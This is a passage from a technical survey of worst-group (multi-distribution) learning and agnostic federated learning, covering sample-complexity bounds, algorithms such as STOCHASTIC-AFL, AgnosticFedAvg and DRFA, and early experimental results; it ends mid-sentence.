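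Some newer bounds are tight enough to give useful numbers in experiments. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) bases its bounds on conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trained model reveals about which examples it was trained on. These bounds were non-trivial for models trained with federated averaging on two datasets. They do not cover the worst mixture on their own. For that, a developer would still need a guarantee for every group, including the one with the fewest examples.

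## How much data is needed when the learner chooses where to sample

The bounds so far take the data as fixed. For example, the Adult data contain 413 people with doctorates, and the learner cannot get more. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can draw another example from any group at any point during training, so it can take few examples from groups that turn out to be easy and many from hard ones. The goal is a low worst-group loss, as in worst-mixture training over the simplex, with as few examples in total as possible.

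Most of the results concern yes-or-no classifiers, so a model's loss on a group is its error rate there. Let OPT be the lowest worst-group error rate of any single model in the class. With high probability, the learner must achieve an error rate of at most OPT + $\epsilon$ on each of the $p$ groups. For one group and a class of VC dimension $d$, this takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Taking that many from every group requires about $dp/\epsilon^2$ examples in total, while the best adaptive methods need about $(d+p)/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $p = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, these formulas give 20 million and 420,000 examples, respectively.

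### When one classifier is right for everyone

The first results assumed that some classifier in the class makes no errors on any group. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, imagined hospitals with different patients that want to predict the same disease. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for such guarantees.) Suppose there are eight hospitals and each wants an error rate of at most 4%. The learner proceeds as follows:

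1. Draw examples from an even mixture of the hospitals and find a classifier with an average error of at most 1%.
2. Test it on a few fresh examples from each hospital. At most half of the hospitals can have an error above 2%, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%.
3. Give the classifier to the hospitals where it passes the test, and repeat with the others.

Each round at least halves the number of hospitals left, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $p$. When $p$ is no larger than about $d$, the total amount of data needed is about $\ln p$ times what a single hospital would need, instead of $p$ times.

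This procedure may give different hospitals different classifiers. To get a single classifier for all of them, Blum and colleagues keep sampling from hospitals that already have a good one until, for every hospital, at least 60% of the classifiers have an error of at most $\epsilon/6$. They then take a majority vote. When the vote is wrong for a patient, at least half of the classifiers are wrong. At most 40% have an error above $\epsilon/6$ for that patient's hospital, so at least a sixth of the good ones must also be wrong. This can happen for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the hospital's patients. The number of samples needed includes a factor of $\ln^2 p$, which *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) reduced to $\ln p$.

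Blum and colleagues also proved that some problems require about $dp/\epsilon$ examples to ensure that every classifier that fits the data is accurate on every group. The bounds in the previous section give this kind of guarantee for all models at once. Adaptive methods need fewer examples because they need a guarantee only for the predictor they output.

### A game between the learner and nature

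The halving argument fails when no model is perfect. If OPT is 20%, a model with an average error of 20% may have 0% error on half of the groups and 40% on the rest. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) therefore returns to the game in which nature chooses the mixture weights and the learner chooses the model.

Nature starts with equal weights and adjusts them by a rule called Hedge. After each round, it multiplies group $k$'s weight by $e^{\eta L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the current model's loss on the group and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if two groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and $\eta = 1$, equal weights become 45% and 55%. The learner responds with a model that suits the new weights.

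Hedge is a no-regret rule, which means that over many rounds nature does nearly as well as if it had put all the weight on the worst group from the start. Let $h_t$ be the model and $\lambda_t$ the weights in round $t$. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, after $T$ rounds it holds for every group $k$ that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_k(h_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\lambda_{t,j}\,L_j(h_t) \;+\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{T}} .$$

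The model that achieves OPT has a loss of at most OPT on every mixture, so if the learner responds well, the first term on the right is at most slightly above OPT. Each group's loss, averaged over the models from all the rounds, is then also at most slightly above OPT. With 50 groups, the last term falls to 0.05 after about 6,300 rounds.

The number of examples depends on how the two players estimate losses. In Haghtalab and colleagues' version, the class is finite and the learner also uses Hedge, with a weight on every model. The learner can estimate every model's loss from one example drawn from the current mixture. Nature needs $p$ examples, one from each group, to estimate the current model's loss on every group. These examples do not depend on the weights, so nature can reuse them for $p$ rounds, and each round uses two new examples on average. For a class of $N$ models, the total is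 about $(\ln N + p\ln p)/\epsilon^2$, smaller than Mohri and colleagues' bound for a fixed sample by a factor of $p$.

### Reusing examples across rounds

Even the linear classifiers on a plane form an infinite class. One way to handle an infinite class is to first use about $dp/\epsilon$ examples to reduce it to a finite list. In *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023), Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao give an algorithm that instead draws $d/\epsilon^2$ fresh examples in each of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds. They also asked whether $(d+p)/\epsilon^2$ examples in total could be enough, which would match a lower bound that was already known.

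Two papers answered yes in December 2023. The method in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the examples used to fit models and adds more only when some group's weight has doubled. The number stored from each group is roughly proportional to the highest weight that group has had so far. If every group held nearly all the weight at some point, these highest weights would add up to nearly $p$ and the method would save nothing.

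The main part of their proof shows that the sum stays within a logarithmic factor of one. Because the learner responds to every rise in a group's weight, a group needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to climb from an eighth of the total weight to a quarter. At most eight groups can hold an eighth at the same time, and the game lasts about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so only a few groups can ever reach a quarter. A more delicate version of the argument, which treats groups that rise together as one, covers the smaller weights.

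Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reduces the number of rounds instead. Hedge needs fewer rounds when the groups' losses are close together, so Peng first uses a cruder version of the algorithm to find models with that property, and then repeats this process. The resulting rate is slightly weaker than Zhang and colleagues', and the algorithm takes exponential time. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) still describes both rates as nearly optimal.

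For $d = 1{,}000$, $p = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Examples, without constants and logarithms | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Enough examples from each group | $dp/\epsilon^2$ | 20 million |
| Fresh examples in every round | $d/\epsilon^4 + p/\epsilon^2$ | 160 million |
| Finite list of models first | $(d+p)/\epsilon^2 + dp/\epsilon$ | 1.4 million |
| Reused examples | $(d+p)/\epsilon^2$ | 420,000 |

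Drawing fresh examples in every round is worse than not adapting at all here, because there are more rounds than groups.

The omitted constants are so large that, with the settings in Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode and a 5% chance of failure, the first round alone would draw about 300 trillion examples for this problem. The theory is therefore useful for understanding how the need for data grows with the number of groups, but not for estimating how many examples to collect. Their result also assumes bounded losses, independent draws from any group on request, and a learner that can find the best model for any weighted set of examples, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

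### Why the output is often a random choice

The guarantee applies to the average over all the rounds' models, so these algorithms return the whole collection and pick one model at random for each prediction. Randomizing can lower the expected loss of the worst-off group. In the earlier three-model example, A and B each fail on one group, and a coin toss between them gives both groups an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for C. But if a developer tosses the coin once and releases A, group 2 has a loss of 1.

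The gap grows with the number of groups. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) describes $p$ models for $p$ groups, each always wrong on a different group and always right on the others. With 50 groups, picking one of the models uniformly at random gives an expected error of 2% on every group, but each model used alone has an error of 100% on one group.

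A majority vote would be right everywhere in this example. In general, the vote is wrong only where at least half of the models are wrong, so its error on any group is at most twice that of the random predictor. If the random predictor has a worst-group error of 5%, the vote's is at most 10%, but at 25% or more the guarantee for the vote is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues proved that requiring a single model from the original class takes about $dp/\epsilon^2$ examples for some problems, the same as without adaptive sampling.

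Larsen and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no efficient algorithm can in general find a single deterministic predictor within $\epsilon$ of OPT. Their hard cases contain groups that disagree about the right answer. Suppose two groups draw evenly from the same set of inputs, and the answer is always yes in one group and always no in the other. A random predictor can get an expected error of 50% on both groups by tossing a coin for each input, but a deterministic predictor must answer yes on exactly half of the set to get 50% on both. With many overlapping sets, it must split all of them in half at once, and finding such a split is a known hard problem even when every group's distribution is known.

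The difficulty disappears if each input has the same distribution of right answers in every group. For a finite set of possible inputs, Larsen and colleagues pick a random model for each input and permanently use its answer for that input. Over many inputs, lucky and unlucky choices roughly cancel in every group. Very common inputs could prevent this, so the algorithm first draws about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples from each group to find them.

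Larsen and colleagues left open whether a slow algorithm could find a single predictor from equally few examples when groups disagree. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) presents an algorithm that outputs a single predictor, but for a related problem in which the groups are overlapping parts of one population. There, an input has the same distribution of answers in every group that contains it, so the hard cases cannot occur.

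### Mildly noisy labels

In a case between perfect labels and groups that disagree, one classifier in the class gives the likelier answer on every input in every group, and the recorded label differs from that answer with a probability below one half, say at most 25%. For a single group, about $d/\epsilon$ examples are then enough, or 20,000 in the running example. With $p$ groups, one might hope that $(d+p)/\epsilon$ examples, or 21,000, would be enough.

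Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, proved that this is impossible, even if each group may have its own classifier. At a noise rate of 25%, the learner needs at least about

$$\frac{d}{\epsilon} + p\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\epsilon^2},\,\frac{d}{\epsilon}\Big\}$$

examples, which is 40,000 in the running example. The second term is the cost of checking. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 30% takes a few hundred examples from the group concerned, and since any group could be the exception, the learner has to check them all. For small classes and high accuracy, checking costs as much as learning each group from scratch. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, both come to 5 million examples, so pooling the groups saves nothing.

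The learner needs even more examples if it has to come close to each group's own lowest possible error when that error is unknown. This goal resembles the adjusted objective in the coin example, which subtracts unavoidable noise from each group's loss. Hanashiro and colleagues showed that it adds a term of at least about $p\sqrt d/\epsilon$ to the number of examples needed, or 32,000 examples here.

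### What federated clients cannot supply

Every change of sampling plan in a federated system requires another round of communication. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied how many rounds a learner needs. Suppose a perfect classifier exists and there are 100 groups, of which one needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each and 89 need 10 each, but the learner doesn't know which are which. In three rounds, it can take 10 examples from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 groups that need more, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With only two rounds, it has to skip one of these steps, and the total is at least 11,000.

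When no model is perfect, they reach the $(d+p)/\epsilon^2$ rate in about $\sqrt p$ rounds. For 50 groups, that is about 7 rounds, compared with about 1,600 for Zhang and colleagues' algorithm. (Both counts omit constants, and the first also omits logarithms.) They also proved that the number of rounds must grow as a power of $p$ in an abstract version of the problem that covers most existing algorithms, so a method that uses far fewer rounds would need a new technique.

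A consortium of hospitals can easily arrange a few rounds of sampling, but a hospital cannot produce patients on request. The mixture weights may fall almost entirely on one hard group, which must then supply about $d/\epsilon^2$ examples by itself (400,000 in the running example). Adaptive sampling reduces the number of examples needed from the easy groups, but if the hard group is also small, its examples run out and the limits for fixed samples apply again.

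With phones, most of the other assumptions also fail. The server cannot reach a particular phone on demand, and a request to a group at noon may reach only the few phones that happen to be charging. Their examples are not a random sample of the group's data, so the loss estimates used to set the group's weight can be wrong. Reusing examples is also difficult when the data stay on phones that will probably take part only once. If people join and leave during training, the losses from early and late rounds come from different populations, so their average may not represent the group at the end.

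A developer with a fixed dataset can still imitate on-demand sampling by drawing training batches from the groups in proportion to their current weights. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao compared this with group DRO, a common method that samples the groups evenly and multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight. On CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, their method reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy under standard settings, against 41.7% for group DRO. With stronger regularization (a penalty on large parameters), the gap was much smaller, at 88.8% against 86.7%. On MultiNLI, a language dataset, their method did better under standard settings (70.3% against 66.6%) but much worse when training stopped early (43.1% against 77.7%).

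## Training algorithms: the model against an adversary that sets the weights

In a federated system, the server holds the mixture weights and the clients hold the data, so the game between the learner and nature requires communication over a network, which takes time. Algorithms for this game all alternate between improving the model and shifting weight to the groups with high losses. They differ in how often the server and clients must communicate and in how many clients must take part.

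### STOCHASTIC-AFL

Mohri and colleagues simplified an existing method for two-player games and called the result STOCHASTIC-AFL. In $L(w,\lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w)$, let $L_k(w)$ now be the average loss on group $k$'s training examples. One step goes as follows:

1. Estimate the gradient of $L$ with respect to the parameters $w$, and the loss of each group, from a few random examples.
2. Move $w$ against its gradient, with step size $\gamma_w$.
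3. Add $\gamma_\lambda$ times each group's estimated loss to that group's weight.
4. Replace the new weights with the nearest point in the mixture set, and $w$ with the nearest allowed parameters.

After $T$ steps, the output is the average of all the $w$'s.

Step 3 uses the losses themselves because the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $L_k(w)$. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 1. Step 3 first gives 0.9 and 1.4, which add up to 2.3. Subtracting 0.65 from each gives the nearest point on the simplex, so the new weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If the objective includes the chi-squared penalty, the server first subtracts $2\mu\lambda_k/q_k$ from each loss. In the earlier 90/10 example, with losses of 0.5 and 1.5 and $\mu = 0.225$, both adjusted losses are 0.15 when the small group's weight is 30%, so the weights stop changing there.

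The algorithm averages the $w$'s because the model and the adversary can cycle instead of settling. In the variant of the coin example where label 1 appears 100% of the time in group 1 and 20% in group 2, group 2 has the higher loss while the prediction is above 1/2. Group 2 therefore gains weight, which pulls the prediction down. When the prediction falls below 1/2, group 2 still has too much weight for a while, so the prediction overshoots. The average prediction is close to 1/2, the right answer.

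Theorem 5 of the 2019 preprint bounds how far the average, $w^A$, is from the best possible worst-mixture loss, $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} L(w^A,\lambda)\Big] \le v + \frac{3}{\sqrt T}\,\big(R_W S_w + R_\Lambda S_\lambda\big).$$

The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in $w$, that the allowed parameters and weights have lengths of at most $R_W$ and $R_\Lambda$, and that the gradients with respect to $w$ and $\lambda$ have lengths of at most $G_w$ and $G_\lambda$. The gradient estimates must be unbiased, with variances of at most $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_\lambda^2$. The bound uses $S_w^2 = G_w^2+\sigma_w^2$ and $S_\lambda^2 = G_\lambda^2+\sigma_\lambda^2$.

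In the proof, the minimax theorem reduces the error to the sum of the two players' average regrets, meaning how much worse each did than with its best fixed choice in hindsight. For a player with step size $\gamma$, the total regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{2R^2}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma T(\sigma^2+G^2)}{2},$$

plus a term for the noise. The first part is large if the steps are too small to get anywhere, and the second if they are so large that they overshoot. At the best step size, each part is $R\sqrt{T(\sigma^2+G^2)}$. The noise term is no larger than that, which explains the factor 3, and dividing by $T$ gives the theorem.

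Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. With 20 groups, weights that can range over the whole simplex, and losses between 0 and 1, the part of the bound that comes from the weights falls to 0.05 after about 1.5 million steps if each step measures the loss of one example from one random group. If each step measures one example from every group, it takes about 144,000 steps. The theorem covers only the loss on the training examples, so the generalization margin must be added to the bound.

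### Two ways to estimate the model's gradient

Mohri and colleagues analyse two estimates of the gradient in $w$. The per-group estimate takes one example from each of the $p$ groups and adds up their gradients with weights $\lambda_k$, which requires $p$ gradient computations. The weighted estimate picks group $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$ and uses one example from it, so it requires only one gradient computation.

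Let $\sigma_I^2$ be the largest variance of the gradients within a group and $\sigma_O^2$ the largest variance between groups. The per-group estimate has variance at most $\sigma_I^2\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, with no between-group term because it always includes every group. The weighted estimate has variance at most $\sigma_I^2+\sigma_O^2$. Averaging $p$ independent copies of the weighted estimate divides this bound by $p$ and makes the two methods use equal computation.

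With 20 equally weighted groups, $\sum_k\lambda_k^2$ is 1/20, so the per-group estimate has lower variance unless the groups have identical gradients. But if one group has 90% of the weight, 19 of the 20 gradient computations go to groups that share the other 10%, and the per-group variance is $0.81\sigma_I^2$. Twenty weighted draws have a variance of at most $0.1\sigma_I^2$ if $\sigma_O^2 = \sigma_I^2$. This is one reason to sample groups by weight, as Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao did in their comparison with group DRO.

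### AgnosticFedAvg: the same game on phones

Every step of STOCHASTIC-AFL needs a round of communication, because the model and the weights both change after each gradient. Ro and colleagues estimate that a direct implementation would take a few hundred thousand rounds, whereas their own Spanish keyboard model trained for 3,000. Phones would also have to send the server their group membership, which people may not want to reveal.

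AgnosticFedAvg, their alternative, keeps the structure of federated averaging. The server stores the weights $\lambda$ and a moving average $\bar N_i$ of how many examples from group $i$ recent rounds contained. One round has four steps:

1. The server computes a scaling vector with entries $\alpha_i = \lambda_i/\bar N_i$ and sends it, with the model, to a random set of clients.
2. Each client counts its examples from each group, $N_i^k$, and measures the model's total loss on them. It also computes its own weight, $\beta^k = \sum_i \alpha_i N_i^k$.
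3. The client trains the model for several steps, counting each example from group $i$ in proportion to $\alpha_i$. It returns the new model, $\beta^k$, the counts and the losses.
4. The server averages the models with weights $\beta^k$, divides total losses by total counts to get each group's average loss, and updates $\lambda$.

Suppose recent rounds averaged 9,000 examples from group 1 and 1,000 from group 2, and $\lambda$ gives each group one half. A phone with 100 examples from group 1 then has a weight of 0.0056. A phone with 100 from group 2 has a weight of 0.05, nine times as much, because the scaling compensates for the fact that group 2 contributes fewer examples.

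To see that this targets the right objective, write $\ell_j(w)$ for the loss on example $j$ and $S_i^k$ for client $k$'s examples from group $i$. The client minimizes its scaled total loss divided by $\beta^k$, and the server multiplies by $\beta^k$ again when it averages:

$$\sum_k \beta^k\,\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_{j\in S_i^k}\ell_j(w)}{\beta^k} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\bar N_i}\sum_k\sum_{j\in S_i^k}\ell_j(w) \approx \sum_i\lambda_i L_i(w).$$

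The approximation is good when this round's counts are close to the moving average. The server can't use the exact counts without asking the clients for them first, which would add another exchange.

The weight update is the multiplicative Hedge rule. Starting from equal weights, with losses of 0.4 and 0.9 and a step size of 1, it gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62, a smaller change than the 0.25 and 0.75 from the projection. In practice the steps are much smaller. Ro and colleagues used 0.005 for Stack Overflow, so the same shift would take 200 rounds if the losses stayed constant.

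### Secure aggregation and the cost of a round

In step 4, the server needs only four sums over clients, which are the sums of the weighted models, the weights, the counts and the losses. The algorithm can therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server the total of the clients' messages but none of the individual ones. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number that one adds to its message and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total. The server learns how many examples from Argentina a round contained, but not which phones they came from. The protection is weaker for rare groups. If only one phone in a round has data from a group, that group's total loss and count are the phone's own, although the server does not know which phone it is.

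In each round of federated averaging, $c$ clients each download and upload a model with $|W|$ parameters, for a total of $2c|W|$ numbers. According to Ro and colleagues, AgnosticFedAvg adds $4cp$ numbers, where $p$ is the number of groups. With 500 clients, three groups and a model of 1.4 million parameters, that means 6,000 numbers on top of 1.4 billion.

AgnosticFedAvg has no proof of convergence, even for convex losses, as Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression*. Ro and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with a known answer. They distributed five groups of points, all on one line, across 50 clients and used the algorithm to find the point that minimizes the largest squared distance to any group's centre. It found that point within 1,000 rounds.

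### When a group is missing from a round

If no client in a round has data from a group, AgnosticFedAvg records a loss of zero for it. The update then leaves that group's weight unchanged and increases all the others, so the missing group's share falls. Suppose a common group has a loss of 0.4 and a rare one a loss of 0.9. Over many rounds, the rare group gains weight only if it is present in more than $0.4/0.9 \approx 44\%$ of them. With 50 clients per round, a group with 1% of the clients is present in about 39% of rounds, so its weight would shrink towards zero even though its loss is more than twice as high.

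Larger groups can be missing from a round too. In one of Ro and colleagues' tests, on images of handwriting, 500 of the 3,400 writers belonged to the harder group. Each round used ten writers, so that group would have been missing from about a fifth of the rounds.

The server could instead reuse the group's last known loss, but this may be out of date because the model has changed since. It could also divide each reported loss by the group's probability of being present. A loss of 0.9 would then count as 2.3 in rounds where the rare group appears and as 0 in the rest. This is right on average, but it makes the weights jump around, especially for rarer groups. It also requires the server to know the probability, which for phones depends on which ones are charging.

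*Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) and *FedeRage* (2026) use "agnostic" in a different sense, to mean that the server does not know how likely each client is to take part. Both study federated averaging in this setting and, for convex losses, prove an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. This error is relative to the objective that the clients' availability induces, so the result does not protect against a different mixture at deployment.

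### Distributionally robust federated averaging

In *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021) treat every client as its own group and use the weights to decide who trains. With $N$ clients, $m$ of them per draw and $\tau$ local steps, a round of their algorithm, DRFA, works like this:

1. The server draws $m$ clients with probabilities $\lambda$ and picks a random step number $t'$ between 1 and $\tau$.
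2. Each of these clients takes $\tau$ training steps on its own data. It returns its final model and a snapshot of the model at step $t'$.
3. The server averages the final models to get the next shared model, and the snapshots to get a test model.
4. It sends the test model to $m$ clients drawn uniformly from all $N$, and each reports its loss on a few examples.
5. The server multiplies the reported losses by $N/m$ and enters zero for everyone else. It adds $\tau\gamma$ times these numbers to the weights, where $\gamma$ is a step size, and projects the result onto the simplex.

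The second draw is uniform because the first favours clients that already have high weights. A client whose weight had reached zero would never be in the first draw, so without the second draw its loss could rise without the server measuring it. Multiplying by $N/m$ corrects for the clients that the server did not sample.

The snapshot stands in for losses that the server did not measure. STOCHASTIC-AFL would have updated the weights after each of the $\tau$ steps, using the model at that step. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 and a client's loss on the successive models is 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which adds up to 4.0. Five times the loss on the last model is 3.0, while five times the loss on a randomly chosen one is 4.0 on average. However, the random choice introduces a variance that grows with $\tau^2$, and the snapshot requires a second exchange with clients in every round.

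For convex losses, Deng and colleagues prove that DRFA's error shrinks as $T^{-3/8}$ after $T$ local steps, with about $T^{3/4}$ rounds of communication. STOCHASTIC-AFL has the faster rate $T^{-1/2}$ but needs $T$ rounds. However, as Bai and colleagues point out, both need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to reach an error of $\epsilon$. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, both take 10,000 rounds, with 10,000 steps for STOCHASTIC-AFL and about 215,000 for DRFA. On these bounds, DRFA's local steps save no communication, although they did in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* that a later algorithm, BiDRO-FedAvg, has the same $T^{-3/8}$ rate up to a fixed error.

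The snapshot is not enough when the objective includes a penalty on the weights, such as the chi-squared penalty, because the penalty's gradient depends on the weights as well as the model. For this case, Deng and colleagues give a variant, DRFA-Prox, that solves a small optimization problem at each weight update and has the same convergence rates.

DRFA suits hospitals much better than phones. The server has to select specific clients, store a weight for each and read each one's loss, which secure aggregation would hide. Storing a weight for a phone is also pointless if the phone takes part in training only once.

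### Local steps and the wrong optimum

Taking several local steps per round can also lead training to the wrong model. Suppose two clients have equal weight and the model is a single number $w$. Client 1's loss is $w^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and client 2's is $2(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The average loss is lowest at 0.8. With a step size of 0.1 and one local step per round, averaging the clients' models converges to 0.8. With ten local steps it converges to 0.60, and with very many to 0.5, halfway between the clients' optima. Client 2's loss is steeper, so it should have more influence, but with enough steps each client reaches its own optimum and the average no longer reflects the difference in steepness.

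Sun and Wei (2022) analysed this drift for two-player problems in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*. In Local SGDA, each client takes several descent steps for the learner and ascent steps for the opponent before the server averages the results. They showed that with constant step sizes, Local SGDA generally ends at the wrong point, even if every gradient is exact. Step sizes that shrink over time remove the error but make training slow.

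Their algorithm, FedGDA-GT, corrects the direction of each local step. At the start of a round, every client sends the server its gradient at the shared model $w$, and the server returns the average, $\nabla f(w)$. Client $i$ then updates its own copy $w_i$ by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\big[\nabla f_i(w_i) - \nabla f_i(w) + \nabla f(w)\big],$$

and the opponent's variables change in the same way with the sign reversed. In the example, the clients' gradients at 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.8, and the average is zero. The first two terms in the bracket cancel at the start of the round, so neither client moves, and 0.8 is a resting point however many local steps there are.

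Sun and Wei proved that the squared distance to the solution then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If the factor is 1/2, ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. The proof requires exact gradients and requires every client to participate in every round. It also requires each client's objective to be strongly convex in the model and strongly concave in the opponent's variables, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The plain worst-mixture objective fails this condition because it is linear in $\lambda$. A chi-squared penalty would supply the curvature in $\lambda$, but it would also change the objective.

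Some later methods for the worst-mixture objective include drift correction. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) presents one of them, DRDM, and tests it with 20 of 30 clients per round, each taking ten local steps.

### What the proofs say about neural networks

Theorem 5 doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. Mohri and colleagues trained non-convex models even though their proof doesn't cover them.

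For such models, the available proofs show only that training approaches a stationary point, roughly one where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the worst-group loss much. Even stating this takes some care, because the worst-group loss $\Phi(w) = \max_k L_k(w)$ has a kink wherever one group overtakes another. If two groups' losses are $1+w$ and $1-w$, then $\Phi(w) = 1+|w|$. It is lowest at 0, but its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere else, however close to 0. The proofs therefore use a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

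$$\Phi_s(w) = \min_v\Big\{\Phi(v) + \frac{1}{2s}\lVert v-w\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

In the example this is $1 + w^2/(2s)$ near 0, and its gradient goes to zero as $w$ does. A small gradient doesn't imply a small loss, though, because a network that performs badly for every group can also be a stationary point.

Bai and colleagues worked out how many rounds different methods need to bring this gradient down to $\epsilon$ with $m$ clients, and offered a faster one, AFL-BR. The counts leave out constants:

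| Method | Rounds | From 10 to 1,000 clients | When $\epsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps for both players | $m^{7/2}/\epsilon^8$ | 10 million times as many | 256 times as many |
| DRFA with one local step | $m^2/\epsilon^8$ | 10,000 times | 256 times |
| DRFA with several local steps | $1/\epsilon^{12} + m^2/\epsilon^8$ | up to 10,000 times | up to 4,096 times |
| AFL-BR | $(\ln m)^2/\epsilon^8$ | 9 times | 256 times |

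If the constants were one, even the best of these bounds would give billions of rounds at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 1{,}000$. They are worst-case upper bounds, and practical training stops far earlier, so they are more useful for understanding how the methods scale than for deciding how long to train.

In every round of AFL-BR, each client sends one gradient and one loss. The server combines the gradients using the weights $\lambda$ and updates the weights multiplicatively, but about every $\sqrt T$ rounds it resets them all to $1/m$. Without resets, a weight that has shrunk for many rounds can take just as many to recover. With two clients and a step size of 1, suppose client 1's loss is lower by 0.5 for 40 rounds. Its weight falls to about two billionths. If its loss is then higher by 0.5, its weight takes another 40 rounds to become equal to the other client's again. After a reset, a client's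 weight never has to grow by more than a factor of $m$. Because the growth is exponential, this takes a number of rounds proportional to $\ln m$, which is the source of the logarithm in the bound. In tests with 100 to 1,000 clients, AFL-BR also needed fewer rounds than DRFA.

### Shorter messages and absent clients

Gradients are large to send, so Bai and colleagues also give a version that compresses them, AFL-COM. A client sends only the largest entries of its gradient, or a random selection of entries. It stores the entries it left out and adds them to its next message, a technique called error feedback.

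If a client's weight changes before it sends a delayed gradient entry, the server applies the wrong weight to that entry. Suppose a client leaves out an entry of 1.0 when its weight is 0.1 and sends it in the next round, when its weight is 0.9. The server then adds 0.9 to the total instead of 0.1. In AFL-COM, clients multiply the gradient by their weight before compressing it, so the stored remainder stays 0.1. If the entries to send are chosen at random, the server and the clients can generate the same selection from a shared seed, so the clients don't need to send the positions. In the tests, sending 10% of the entries this way gave about the same accuracy for the worst client as sending all of them.

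AFL-BR and AFL-COM need every client in every round, which is feasible for a consortium of hospitals but not for a phone network. DRFA can run with only some of the clients in each round, but in Bai and colleagues' analysis, collecting losses from only a tenth of the clients makes the bound on the noise in the weight update about ten times as large.

*First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (March 2026) applies a softmax, which turns losses into weights, to only the clients selected in a round. It shows that absent clients add an error proportional to $1/(n\,|\ln(1-r)|)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $r$ is the fraction that takes part. Raising participation from 10% to 50% reduces this error by a factor of about 6.6, and full participation eliminates it.

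## What worst-mixture training gained and cost in experiments

Convergence proofs don't tell a developer how much the worst-off group gains in practice, or what the other groups pay for it. Experiments measure both, and the two numbers together give the break-even share. Suppose worst-mixture training lowers the hard group's loss by $a$ and raises everyone else's by $b$. If the hard group has share $s$ of the users, the overall loss falls when $sa > (1-s)b$, so the break-even share is

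$$s = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

For example, if training improves performance by 1 point on the hard group and lowers it by 3 points on everyone else, it helps overall only if the hard group makes up more than 75% of deployment. Neither of the two papers that first tested the method, in 2019 and 2021, includes this calculation, but their published results provide enough data to do it.

### Three datasets from 2019

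Mohri and colleagues used the whole simplex as the mixture set in all their experiments. On the Adult data, they trained a logistic regression to predict income. Compared with average-loss training, worst-mixture training raised accuracy on people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it on everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%, averaged over 50 runs. With a gain of $a = 1.92$ percentage points and a loss of $b = 2.04$, the break-even share is 52%. People with doctorates make up 1.3% of the training data, so worst-mixture training would improve overall accuracy only for a very different user base, such as a university faculty. For a population like the one in the data, overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%.

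A model trained only on the 413 doctorate holders was 73.6% accurate on that group, about four points better than the ordinary model. But that model was right on only 53.1% of the other people. Worst-mixture training closed about half of the four-point gap and was a far better compromise than discarding everyone else's data.

The second experiment imitated a phone keyboard, which the same person may use for chat and for email. Mohri and colleagues combined about 300,000 sentences of film dialogue, averaging 8 words, with about 50,000 sentences of longer written documents, averaging 20. They trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent neural network, to predict the next word. Perplexity on documents fell from 97.0 to 86.3, while perplexity on conversation rose from 62.5 to 78.5. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the comparison has to use logarithms:

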